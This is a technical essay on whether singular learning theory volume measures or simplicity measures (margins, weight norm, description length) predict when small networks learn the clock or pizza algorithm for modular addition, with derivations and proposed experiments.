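Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a way to do this. Suppose a trained network sits at a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero,

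V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m matter less when ε is very small.

For a network with a single weight x and a loss of x², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) is 2√ε and λ is ½. If the loss is x⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so V(ε) is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With N weights and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction, λ is N/2, so 2λ is roughly the number of weights that the solution constrains. A lower λ means a larger volume, and at an ε of one millionth, reducing λ by 1 makes the volume a million times larger if c and m stay the same.

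The theory then asks how much probability a Bayesian learner, who starts from the prior and updates it on the training data, would give to each region of weight space. The probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example at the bottom of the region. For two regions in the same network, the odds of a pizza against a clock are approximately

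exp(n(L_clock − L_pizza)) · n^(λ_clock − λ_pizza)

With the roughly 2,785 training pairs in the 2023 experiments, a difference of 1 in λ changes the odds by a factor of about 2,785, and a difference of 10 by a factor of about 10³⁴. A difference in average loss of about 0.003 would offset a difference of 1 in λ. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had a loss of around 10⁻⁷, so between two networks that fit this well, a difference in λ would affect the odds far more than the difference in loss.

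A volume forecast therefore needs the loss and λ for both clock-like and pizza-like regions, taken from networks with the same width, attention rate and training set.

The constant c can't always be ignored, though. Suppose each of 512 hidden units serves one frequency. There are 3⁵¹² ways to divide the units among three frequencies and 5⁵¹² among five. If each division forms its own region, the five-frequency solutions have about e²⁶² times as many regions, which has the same effect as a difference of 33 in λ. If clocks and pizzas tend to use different numbers of frequencies, comparing λ alone could give the wrong answer.

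The loss in the 2023 experiments has no true minimum at any finite setting of the weights, because once a network answers every pair correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss further. Weight decay stops the logits from growing, but λ as defined above doesn't strictly exist for these networks. Researchers can still measure how the volume changes at a chosen tolerance, though the result may depend on the tolerance.

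Training also differs from Bayesian learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses λ to rank solutions that fit the data about equally well, and treats the path training takes between them as a separate question. A lower λ for pizzas would therefore be a reason to expect more of them, but it wouldn't guarantee that training finds them within 20,000 steps.

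### Estimates from trained networks

Counting the settings around a network with 210,000 weights is impossible, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the start. If the loss stays low as the weights change, many nearby settings also have low loss, and λ is low.

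When this method was applied to modular addition in 2023, the estimates of λ grew in proportion to p for networks that generalised, and roughly with p² for networks that memorised a random table, as does the number of entries in the table. λ can therefore distinguish generalising from memorising, and at large p it is lower for generalising, as a volume account requires.

The same measurements included networks with four to seven circles for one value of p, and their estimates were all within about 10% of each other. That agreement is too loose to show that a comparison of clocks and pizzas doesn't need to match the number of circles exactly. If λ were 500, a 10% difference would be 50 units and would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁷². Clocks and pizzas could differ in λ by far less than the scatter in these estimates and still have very different volumes.

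The researchers who made these measurements also planned to publish a method for telling pizza circuits from clock circuits. Sorting their networks with it would have given the comparison needed for a forecast, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, built on this work by training 500 networks to add modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after grokking and tested whether the difference in free energy predicted how long grokking took. The relationship had the expected direction, but the fit was weak.

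A separate test in the same paper indicates how accurate the sampler is. For a simple linear network made of two matrices, theory gives the true λ as a quadratic function of the rank, which is the number of independent directions that pass through the network. The estimates followed a curve of the right shape, but with coefficients 13% to 14% too small. An error like this might cancel when comparing a clock and a pizza with the same architecture, but only if the sampler underestimates both equally.

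Cullen and colleagues tracked λ during the training of a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. In 100 runs with p = 53, the average estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, even though the sampler used only the training pairs. In trained networks, λ grew linearly with both p and the number of hidden units. In the 2023 measurements, λ had grown more slowly than the size of the network.

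The sampler's settings may explain some of that disagreement. Lakkapragada used steps 30 times as large as those of Cullen and colleagues, who treat their λ estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale factor. A λ for clocks from one paper therefore can't be compared with a λ for pizzas from another.

### A formula for squaring units

Cullen and colleagues also derived λ exactly for their squaring network. Each hidden unit has d input weights and p output weights. With p = 59 and separate inputs for the two numbers, d is 118, so a unit has 177 weights. One combination of them is redundant, because doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the unit's effect unchanged. If the remaining 176 all have independent effects, each adds ½ to λ. For K hidden units,

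λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

which is 88 per unit, or 45,056 for a layer of 512. The formula applies up to about 2,350 units. With more than that, the network can already represent every quadratic function of its inputs, and λ stops growing.

The formula doesn't include frequencies or phases, so two generic solutions with the same number of units have the same λ, whatever algorithm they use. If clocks and pizzas were both generic, λ would give neither an advantage, and the forecast would depend on the loss and the constant c.

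λ can be lower when some units are redundant. If a solution amounts to only K_eff distinct, non-zero units, Cullen and colleagues replace K with K_eff, as long as those units are generic themselves. A network with 100 redundant units out of 512 would then have a λ that is 8,800 lower. An algorithm that regularly left more units redundant would have an enormous advantage in volume.

The eight-unit version of the pizza may not have that advantage, because the 44 units that Zhong and colleagues found serving one circle in a trained pizza network had different phases, so they weren't copies of one another. Cullen and colleagues likewise take the steady growth of λ with width as a sign that wider networks are not just smaller ones with spare units.

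The formulas for λ need care even in the comparison they were meant for. For a memorising network with p = 59 and 512 units, λ should lie between about 3,450 and 15,100, far below the 45,056 for a generic solution that generalises. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the memorising solution has more volume, but the measured curves indicate the opposite. The mismatch arises because the memorising formula treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights, so the two values of λ describe different spaces.

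### What shared waves do to the count

The generic formula assumes that the units have no special relationship to one another, but in a trained modular addition network, units with the same frequency have input weights made from the same few waves. Cullen and colleagues note that such relationships can lower λ, but they don't calculate the effect for waves.

Part of the prediction can be worked out for simple neurons. At each frequency, the input weights combine four waves in a torus and two in a disc, and the output weights combine two waves in both cases. This limits the number of independent ways that small adjustments to these neurons can change the network's function.

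| Kind of solution | Independent changes to the function, p = 59 |
|---|---|
| Generic units | 176 for each unit |
| Torus | At most 1,502 for each frequency |
| Disc | At most 641 for each frequency |

The count is 17,600 for 100 generic units but at most 1,502 for 100 units that share a frequency, and adding more units doesn't raise that limit. So solutions made of waves are much less constrained than the generic formula implies, and discs are less constrained than tori.

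These counts give only a lower bound on λ, equal to half the number of independent changes. An adjustment with no first-order effect can still have a second-order effect, and each such adjustment can add as much as ¼ to λ. If the difference in the table carried over to λ in full, the disc would have an advantage of about 430 units for each frequency, but second-order effects could shrink or reverse it.

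The loss favours the torus, which has independent phases, over a representation with equal phases. Cullen and colleagues train their network to give the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0, for all input pairs. With squaring units and equal phases, the signal contains the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2), so the score for the right answer varies with a − b. Even the best output weights then leave a third of the variance in the target scores unexplained. With independent phases, the variation with a − b cancels, as it does in Gromov's construction.

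In the free energy, the penalty for the discs' remaining errors grows in proportion to n, while their advantage in volume grows only with log n. The addition table also contains no noise, so a Bayesian learner who knew this would weight the errors heavily. The derived prediction for this network is therefore a torus, even if discs have a lower λ.

This agrees with the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found tori in networks that concatenate their inputs. The agreement only weakly supports a volume account, because the argument depends mostly on the loss. The argument also doesn't apply to the transformers from 2023. Their loss only requires the right answer to score well above the others, which the pizza algorithm can achieve for every pair of inputs.

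### Why the attention rate has to stay fixed

Comparing λ for a typical pizza at an attention rate of 0 and a typical clock at 1 would be easier, but it would not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the attention rate also changes what the weights do. At the default width, 32,768 weights serve only to calculate the attention scores. They contribute nothing to λ when attention is constant, because they have no effect on the output, but can contribute up to 16,384 when attention is trainable. The constant-attention network could have a much lower λ for this reason alone.

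Lakkapragada found a similar problem when comparing two models of a wave-shaped curve. A wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a small model built from waves generalised. The memorising network had the lower λ because it had so many redundant weights. A lower λ indicates the preferred solution only when both solutions are available in the same parameter space.

When attention is fully trainable, the network can learn either algorithm, but there is some reason to expect the pizza to have an advantage, because it can leave all the attention scores equal. The scores depend on the product of query weights and key weights. In a simplified case with one query weight q and one key weight k, the pizza requires qk to be close to 0, while the clock requires it to be close to some other value, such as 1. Near q = k = 0, either weight can move quite far while the other stays small. The exponent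 λ is ½ for both algorithms, but V(ε) for the pizza has an additional factor of log(1/ε).

With full matrices, λ itself can differ between solutions. In the linear networks that Lakkapragada tested, λ rises with the rank of the product of the two matrices. A product close to zero, as in the pizza algorithm, should therefore constrain fewer weights than one that has to represent a wave.

That argument covers only the attention scores. The pizza algorithm relies more on the hidden layer, which could therefore be more constrained. Nobody appears to have calculated or measured how these effects balance. A volume account based on the attention scores alone would tend to predict pizzas, but this is a guess.

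### Measuring volume directly

Researchers could instead estimate the volume directly, without λ. No published study appears to have done this for clocks and pizzas, but two existing methods could be adapted.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume by moving a trained network's weights in a random direction until its behaviour changes by more than a set amount. They repeat this for many directions and calculate the volume from the distances. A few very long directions account for nearly all of the volume, and random directions almost always miss them, which can make the estimate too small by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they steer the search towards flatter directions, using information that the Adam optimizer already collects during training.

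Their results fit the volume account. The estimated volume was smaller for an image classifier they had deliberately trained to generalise badly than for a normal one. But they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They mostly report the probability that weights drawn at random would behave like the trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put this at one in 10^360,000,000. An error that is small relative to that exponent could easily be larger than the difference between the exponents for a clock and a pizza.

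The measure of behaviour would probably have to change too. Scherlis and Belrose use the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two networks give to each answer, and usually allow a divergence of up to 0.01. Suppose a clock gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999 and a pizza gives it 0.999. If both spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers, the divergence is only about 0.0007, so they would count as behaving alike. A stricter limit would help, but in the image classifier a limit of 10⁻⁶ was so small that rounding errors spoiled the estimate. Comparing logits instead of probabilities might work better, because the dependence on a − b remains visible in the logits.

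Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) applied the other method to modular addition in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. They used a one-layer transformer with trainable attention, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, and had it add modulo 67. They divided the possible networks into cells by training loss and test accuracy. Their sampler moved through weight space and kept a running estimate of each cell's volume, which pushed it away from cells it had already visited often. Eventually it should spend about the same time in every cell, and the running estimates then give the relative volumes.

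At low training loss, the cells with the most volume had high test accuracy. During training with AdamW, networks had lower test accuracy than the largest cells at the same loss, and matched them only when they grokked. Zhang and colleagues also found no bottleneck in volume between memorising and generalising networks, so they describe grokking as a slow drift towards the larger region. The prediction that the solution with more volume generalises is therefore well supported for an architecture that allows both clocks and pizzas.

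However, clocks and pizzas fall into the same cells because both have low loss and perfect accuracy. Researchers could separate them by replacing test accuracy with a measure of how strongly the correct logit depends on a − b. They could also classify each network that the sampler visits in the cell with the lowest loss and highest accuracy. If the sampler moves freely within that cell, the shares of clocks, pizzas and other mechanisms would estimate their shares of the volume. Because the sampler might get stuck among clocks or among pizzas, runs starting from each kind would have to give the same shares.

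This would be feasible but would take a lot of computing time. The published run for modular addition took 60 million updates at about 100 GPU-hours per million, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours in total. The result would also depend on the limits researchers place on the size of the weights, since without limits the volume would be infinite. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the overall size of the weights instead, the gap between trained networks and the largest cells shrank considerably.

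Even accurate volume estimates might not predict which algorithm a network learns. Pakman and colleagues studied small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated the test accuracy of a typical network that fits its training data and compared it with the accuracy that gradient training achieved. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical solution for one network had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed with more data, but gradient training still found solutions that were unusual for their region of weight space. If the same is true in modular addition, networks could learn pizzas less often than clocks even if pizzas occupy most of the volume.

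## What simplicity accounts predict

Whether the clock or the pizza algorithm is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. Possible measures include the operations an algorithm needs, the margin it achieves, the size of its weights and the length of its shortest description. These don't all give the same answer, so a simplicity account makes a definite prediction only after someone chooses one.

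### Counting operations

The clock's formula looks simpler because its logit is a single cosine and is exact, while the pizza's has an extra factor and is approximate. But both use four nonlinear steps per frequency, since the clock multiplies four pairs of coordinates and the minimal pizza takes four absolute values.

The ranking changes if both algorithms have to be built from ReLU units. The pizza's four absolute values take eight units. The clock's products can be built by writing uv as ¼[(u+v)² − (u−v)²] and approximating each square with straight segments. With three ReLU units per square, the four products take 24 units, and each coordinate of the result is off by at most 0.125, similar to the pizza's 0.17. This construction also requires the hidden layer to receive a and b separately.

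Attention computes products more directly, but only a few of them. Each head provides one multiplier for a given pair of inputs, and each frequency needs two, one made from cosines and one from sines, to get all four products. Four heads are therefore enough for only two frequencies, and these networks typically use three or more. The pizza algorithm doesn't have this limit, because a hidden layer of 512 units has room for 64 copies of the eight-unit version.

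Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument. They say the key difference between the algorithms is the nonlinear operation each requires, and suggest that networks with no built-in tendency to multiply may favour the pizza algorithm. On this view, which algorithm is simpler depends on the architecture. This fits how the learned algorithm changes with both attention rate and width on their map.

This explanation's weakness is that it has no measure of each operation's complexity. The predicted boundary between clocks and pizzas depends on whether one multiplication by attention counts as much as ten ReLU units or a hundred. A strict count would even favour the pizza everywhere, because ReLU units are always available and the pizza needs nothing else. The clocks that appear with fully trainable attention would then need some other advantage.

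### Margins

The margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, is an obvious candidate. It can be computed from the two formulas. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44 at equal amplitude, the clock gives the right answer a score of 3 and its closest rival 1.94, so its margin is 1.06 for every pair of inputs. The pizza's margin depends on a − b:

| a − b | Pizza's margin | Distance of the closest rival from the right answer |
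|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 20 |
| ±29 | 0.20 | 24 |
| ±2 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ±26 | 0.07 | 20 |

The worst case is a − b = ±26, where the pizza's margin is about 14 times smaller than the clock's. The rival answer 20 places away has cosines of 0.99 and 0.86 at frequencies 3 and 44, so these frequencies barely separate it from the right answer. Frequency 17 would separate them easily, but its pizza factor at this difference is only 0.03. Averaged over all pairs, the pizza's margin is about 0.52, roughly half the clock's.

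The clock's advantage doesn't depend on these particular frequencies. The pizza's factors never exceed 1, so at equal amplitude its margin can't exceed the clock's. But using more frequencies narrows the gap. With all 29, the clock's margin is 29.5, and the pizza's is 12.5 for every pair with a ≠ b.

Companion circles also narrow the gap. At 0.42 times the strength of the main circles, they raise the pizza's worst margin at the original three frequencies from 0.07 to about 0.5.

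At equal amplitude, the clock has the larger margin at every width and every attention rate above zero. This would explain why networks learn clocks at full attention, but it predicts no boundary between clocks and pizzas.

A network's normalised margin is its smallest margin over the whole data set, after rescaling the weights so that their norm is 1. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible normalised margin. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) builds on this link between margins and training to work out which networks reach the maximum in modular addition.

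Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, no attention and no constants, with separate input weights for a and b. The network needs at least 4(p − 1) units, or 232 for p = 59, and the data set has to be the full table. The norm is also a special one: take the ordinary length of each unit's weight vector, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root. The largest possible margin is then

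√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

which is about 0.0006 for p = 59. In any network that reaches it, every active unit has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases, and the network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a network to maximise the margin and the other chooses the input pairs with the smallest margin. Morwani and colleagues find a network and a distribution of pairs that are each the best reply to the other. The distribution is uniform, so every pair has the same margin in any optimal network.

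That rules out a network made only of discs, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If every unit had equal phases, pairs with a = b would have a larger margin than other pairs. Varied phases remove the difference, so the margin account predicts a torus in this architecture. In 2025, two years after the theorem, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in networks that concatenate their inputs. This is a success for the margin account, although the 2023 experiments had already shown that the logits of such networks hardly depend on a − b.

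The theorem poorly predicts what the transformers on the map learn, since they use only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all the frequencies, as the theorem requires. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number to roughly the logarithm of p. For ReLU units with the ordinary norm, Morwani and colleagues have only experimental evidence. In a network that added modulo 71, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a unit's weights, compared with almost 100% for squaring units.

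Margin maximization also describes only the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) tracks a squaring network as it learns to add modulo 20, with inputs built from three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learns the frequencies one at a time, and the loss plateaus before each one. According to the paper, explaining precisely why networks learn such waves at all is still an open problem.

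### Weight norm per unit of logit

Comparing the algorithms at equal amplitude ignores how large the weights must be for each to reach that amplitude. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Weight decay penalizes the weights of every circuit, so training should gradually strengthen the efficient circuits and weaken the others.

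Varma and colleagues developed the idea to explain why networks switch from memorising to generalising. A memorising circuit has to store every new training pair, so, unlike a generalising circuit, it becomes less efficient as the data set grows. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore be more efficient. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough subset of the pairs. It did, and the critical size hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

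These successful forecasts are good evidence that efficiency matters, but clocks and pizzas both generalise, and Varma and colleagues didn't compare them. They found that generalising networks varied considerably in efficiency from one random start to another, and suggest the choice of frequencies may be responsible. A mixture of algorithms could be another reason.

We can extend the idea to the attention rate α. As α falls, the clock needs stronger value and output matrices because its product term has weight α/2, while the pizza can use weaker ones because its sum has weight 1 − α/2.

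Let C be the strength the clock needs at α = 1, divided by the strength the pizza needs for the same smallest margin. At other attention rates, the ratio is

C · (2 − α)/α

which is 3C at α = ½, 7C at ¼ and 19C at 0.1. The two algorithms cost the same when this ratio is 1, which gives a boundary at

α* = 2C/(1 + C)

If C is below 1, the clock needs a smaller weight norm than the pizza above α* and a larger one below it. The weight norm therefore accounts for a boundary with clocks on the correct side, but it can't be used to locate that boundary because nobody has measured C. Judging by the margins alone, C would be about 1/14 for a pizza without companions, which would put the boundary at 0.13. With companions, C would be about ½ and the boundary would be at about 0.65. Both estimates leave out the norm of the companions themselves and of the query and key weights, which only the clock needs.

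The observed boundary also moves to higher α in wider networks. For the norm to explain this, C would have to grow with width, and there is no clear reason why it should. Splitting a ReLU unit into n copies, each with its input and output weights divided by √n, changes neither the combined output nor the sum of the squared weights. Extra hidden units therefore don't reduce the norm the pizza needs, except by making its numerical integration more accurate. That benefit is probably small for the networks on the map, since even the narrowest have 128 hidden units, or about 40 for each of three frequencies.

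A different norm might give a different answer. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof about AdamW when every step uses the whole training set, as in the 2023 experiments. The proof shows that if training settles, it settles at a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the loss while keeping every weight below a cap. The cap is 1 divided by the weight decay factor, so it would be 0.5 for Zhong and colleagues and 100 for Yip and colleagues.

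Under a cap like this, extra units help because each can have weights up to the limit. But they would also help the clock if its signal passes through the hidden layer, and Yip and colleagues note that the part of the signal that bypasses it contributes little to the logits. Wider heads would also favour the clock by making large attention scores easier to produce, so the boundary could move either way.

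Zhong and colleagues' finding of the pizza algorithm at width 1,024 with fully trainable attention is therefore hard to reconcile with this account. Either C had risen to at least 1 at that width, or training had found the less simple algorithm.

The norm account also predicts that stronger weight decay should move the boundary to higher α, unlike the critical data size in Varma and colleagues' experiments. The pizza's signal passes through six sets of weights: the embeddings, the value and output matrices, the two matrices of the hidden layer and the final matrix. The clock's product term uses the same six and also depends on the attention scores, which bring in the embeddings twice more and the query and key matrices, making ten factors in all. If every weight shrinks by 10%, the pizza's signal therefore falls by 47% and the clock's by 65%. No published experiment appears to have tested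 this prediction.

### Description length

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weight norm alone is not enough to measure simplicity, because small weights can still hold a lot of information in their later digits. The paper measures how far a network can be compressed before its behaviour changes too much. Its program rounds the weights, replaces the weight matrices with simpler approximations and compresses the result with an ordinary file compressor. It searches for the settings that give the smallest file while keeping the loss within a set tolerance.

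In one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113, the compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell when they generalised. Without weight decay or another restraint, it stayed high and the networks never generalised. Rounding alone did not reveal the fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay, so the result depends on having a good compressor.

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Junjie Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used another estimate of complexity on a 48-layer transformer that did arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted the weights into four levels, cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and looked up how readily short programs generate each block. The estimate also dropped sharply when the network generalised. They identify the final algorithm as the clock because the embeddings were concentrated in a few frequencies, but a pizza network's embeddings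 would be too.

Neither paper compares clocks with pizzas, and the published settings may be too coarse for that comparison. DeMoss and colleagues' main results allow the loss to change by up to 1, while guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of only 4.7. At that tolerance, the compressor could probably discard a pizza's companion circles.

The description lengths of the two algorithms can be partly compared without a compressor. With trainable attention, a pizza's query and key weights can stay at zero, which takes almost no space to describe, while a clock's must be specified. The pizza's companion circles add to its length, since six circles take more space to describe than three. The pizza probably has the shorter description overall, but this is a guess.

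The prediction is clearer for networks that concatenate their inputs. They should learn a disc, because its description is shorter. A disc has the same input weights for a and b, so it needs only one set, while a torus needs a second phase for every hidden unit. At 8 bits per phase, a disc with 512 units would save about 4,000 bits. The minimum description length principle, which DeMoss and colleagues use, also counts the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the training data. But with 2,785 training pairs, an extra loss of 0.001 per pair adds only about 4 bits. Discs can fit the data closely enough to keep this small, since Zhong and colleagues' pizza network without attention had a loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

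Description length therefore favours the disc in concatenating networks, but training produces a torus. The margin account correctly predicts the torus, which is some reason to prefer it.

Yip and colleagues instead measure compression by the work needed to check an explanation of a network. Checking the hidden layer on every input takes about 228 million multiplications at the default width. They aimed for a method whose step count grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 steps. They achieved this for the pizza's hidden layer by treating the layer as an integral. Nobody seems to have done the same for a clock, so ranking the two algorithms this way would mostly reflect which one researchers have studied more closely.

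### Which verdicts came before the map

Zhong and colleagues introduced the pizza algorithm in the same paper as the map of where each algorithm appears, so no earlier publication could have predicted that map. They published their own explanation with the results. The papers by Varma and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues followed a few months later, and neither discusses the map.

| Measure | Favours | Boundary in α | Movement with width | Relation to the 2023 map |
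|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Pizza, unless attention makes multiplication cheap | Right direction, no position | Right direction | Explanation published with it |
| Margin at equal amplitude | Clock | None | None | Needs only the two formulas |
| Norm per unit of logit | Clock at high α and pizza at low α, if C is below 1 | Right direction, position depends on C | No clear direction | Derived afterwards |
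| Description length | Probably pizza | None derived | None derived | No clock–pizza measurement |

The margin prediction is the only one in the table that someone who knew both formulas could have made without any trained networks or free choices. Alone, it would have been wrong for much of the map, because it predicts clocks wherever attention can multiply. The norm argument also uses only the architecture, but anyone who derives it now already knows which side the pizzas are on and can choose C to fit.

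Researchers could measure C without that knowledge by training a few clocks and pizzas at α = 1 and comparing the weight norms they need for the same smallest margin. They could then calculate α* before training any networks at intermediate attention rates. Repeating the measurement at several widths would show whether C grows with width.

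## Testing the predictions with the architecture held fixed

A prediction tests the volume and simplicity accounts only if the same architecture can learn either of the two solutions, because otherwise the architecture alone determines which one it learns. Transformers with an attention rate above zero can learn either clocks or pizzas. Networks that concatenate their inputs can learn either discs or tori, as can networks that add separate embeddings for a and b.

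No one appears to have counted clocks and pizzas over many random initializations at a single attention setting near the boundary. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues came closest, with 703 networks of each attention type, but only at the two extremes of the setting. Other experiments show what training does within one architecture. They matter here because volume and simplicity accounts rank finished networks by free energy, weight norm or margin, and leave out the route that training takes.

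### Pizzas under full attention

The prediction from margins at equal amplitude is a clock in every run. After several tries with fully trainable attention, Zhong and colleagues found a pizza at width 1,024, which is enough to contradict that prediction.

One network is not enough to estimate how often pizzas occur. If "several" means five and only the last network was a pizza, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pizzas runs from about 0.5% to 60%. The earlier networks may also not have been clocks. Zhong and colleagues wanted a circular network, and only 34% of the one-layer runs on their map were circular. At that rate, it takes about three tries on average to get a circular network, so pizzas could even be the majority among circular networks of this width.

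An account based on weight norm predicts one algorithm for each setting, the one with the lowest norm. If clocks and pizzas both occur at width 1,024, this account needs an extra assumption, such as that some runs stop before they reach the lowest-norm solution. An account based on volume can explain a mixture only if the two algorithms have almost the same free energy.

In one network with fully trainable attention, Zhong and colleagues saw pizza-like stripes early in training that later faded. The formula for an attention head may explain why the stripes come first. The multiplying term contains tanh(s/2), where the score difference s is a product of embeddings, query weights and key weights. If all of these start small, s is close to zero and the head outputs mostly a plain sum. A network with trainable attention therefore starts out close to a constant-attention network, whichever algorithm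 it ends up learning.

The disappearance of the stripes mildly supports end-state accounts, because this network did not keep the pattern it formed first. But it also means that a network using the pizza algorithm at the end of a run could still be changing to the clock algorithm. The pizza network at width 1,024 might have become a clock with further training, and Zhong and colleagues do not report whether they tried training it longer.

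### Starting weights

He and colleagues, who studied networks that add modulo 23, worked out how a hidden unit comes to have a single frequency. At the start, its random weights contain every frequency. For each one, let u be the strength of the wave in the unit's input weights, v the strength of the wave in its output weights, and D the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, the frequencies don't affect one another, and each grows according to

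du/dt ≈ 2p · u · v · cos D

dv/dt ≈ p · u² · cos D

Meanwhile, the gap D shrinks towards zero. A frequency with a small gap grows faster, and its growth speeds up as u and v increase. The frequency that starts with the strongest waves and the smallest gap soon outgrows the others. He et al. call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. Their proof covers squaring units that start with small weights and are trained on the full table.

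An end-state account cannot predict which frequencies a particular run will learn, only how outcomes are distributed over many runs. When p is prime, multiplying every input by a fixed number turns one frequency into another without changing the task, so every frequency has the same volume, norm and margin.

The number of frequencies is fairer to predict, but it also varies. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined three two-layer transformers that added modulo 53 and differed only in their random seeds. Networks trained this way can differ in which frequencies they use and how many. Continued training with weight decay also added frequencies, so the final number depends partly on when training stops.

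The networks studied by He and colleagues add their inputs, so every unit has the same phase for a and b, and the result is always a disc. Their argument extends to units with separate phases φ_L and φ_R for a and b, where the gap is D = φ_L + φ_R − ψ and ψ is the output phase. Averaged over all input pairs, the match between a unit's output and the right answer depends on the phases only through D, because moving φ_L forwards and φ_R back by the same amount renumbers the inputs without changing their sums. Early training therefore closes the gap but does not push the difference between φ_L and φ_R towards zero. If the two input waves are equally strong, that difference keeps its random starting value, and random differences across many units produce a torus.

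The tori in concatenating networks might therefore form because they have the largest margin, or because they preserve the randomness of the starting phases. Researchers could test this by starting a concatenating network as a disc, with nearly equal input weights for a and b. The phases should drift apart during training if margins matter most, and stay close together if the start matters most.

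The argument from starting phases also predicts tori in the adding network with separate embeddings, but in 2023 that network behaved much like the ordinary adding network. The argument assumes that each unit's weights are independent, which may not hold when all the units share the embeddings.

### What is in place before a network generalises

The phases may settle well before a network generalises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes networks with concatenated inputs trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, some with deliberately wrong labels. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the trained networks got only 0.40% of the unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

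The next step was to extract each hidden unit's main frequency and three phases, and build a new network from ideal waves with those values. The input weights became square waves and the output weights became cosines. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 random starts. The procedure also gave substantial accuracy when applied to networks saved as soon as they had memorised their training data. A control with random weights indicated that the procedure itself does not supply the algorithm.

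The phases also determine whether a network has a disc or a torus, so it may be possible to identify the shape while the network still fails on nearly every unseen pair. In that case, comparing the volumes or norms of finished discs and tori would explain which shape the network ends up with only if the phases can still change after it has memorised its data.

Accounts of what a network ends up learning also leave out how fast it learns. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained transformers to add modulo 113 on 30% of the pairs. With trainable attention and layer normalisation, they took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise at one learning rate and 7,800 at a higher one. Yildirim then gave every input the same fixed attention weight. All ten runs, each from a different random start, reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs, and Yildirim reports that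 the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared. The published curves cover one of these runs and show training and test accuracy rising together.

Yildirim did not use the clock–pizza measures, and describes the pizza as a kind of piecewise memorisation. That description doesn't fit the 2023 pizzas, which were correct on every withheld pair. But uniform attention passes a plain sum to the hidden layer, so the fast networks are probably closer to pizzas than to clocks. If solutions based on a sum form faster, a network might learn one before a clock develops, even if the clock has a lower norm or more volume.

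However, this experiment compares two architectures. Networks with trainable attention typically start with fairly even attention weights, so they should have been able to learn the fast solution, but they still memorised first. How quickly a restricted network learns a solution may therefore be a poor predictor of how quickly a more flexible one learns it.

### Changing the learning rule

A more direct test of end-state accounts changes the learning rule but keeps the network, data and starting weights the same. Sager and colleagues did this with networks that concatenate their inputs and add modulo 31. Ordinary training gives some neurons much larger gradients than others. Their modified rule rescales the gradient of each neuron in the first hidden layer to the average gradient length in that layer, without changing its direction.

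They measured the share of neurons in use as

(Σ aⱼ)² / (n · Σ aⱼ²)

where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector and n is the number of neurons. The share is 1 if all neurons have outgoing weights of the same length and 1/n if only one neuron has any. It rose from 0.60 to 0.99 under the modified rule, while the quantities that end-state accounts rely on hardly changed.

| Quantity | Ordinary rule | Modified rule |
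|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons in use | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | about 0.04 | about 0.04 |
| Average margin | 5.02 | 5.15 |
| Weight norm | 26.1 | 26.7 |

Someone who knew only the loss, margin and norm of these two circuits could not have predicted which one a network would learn.

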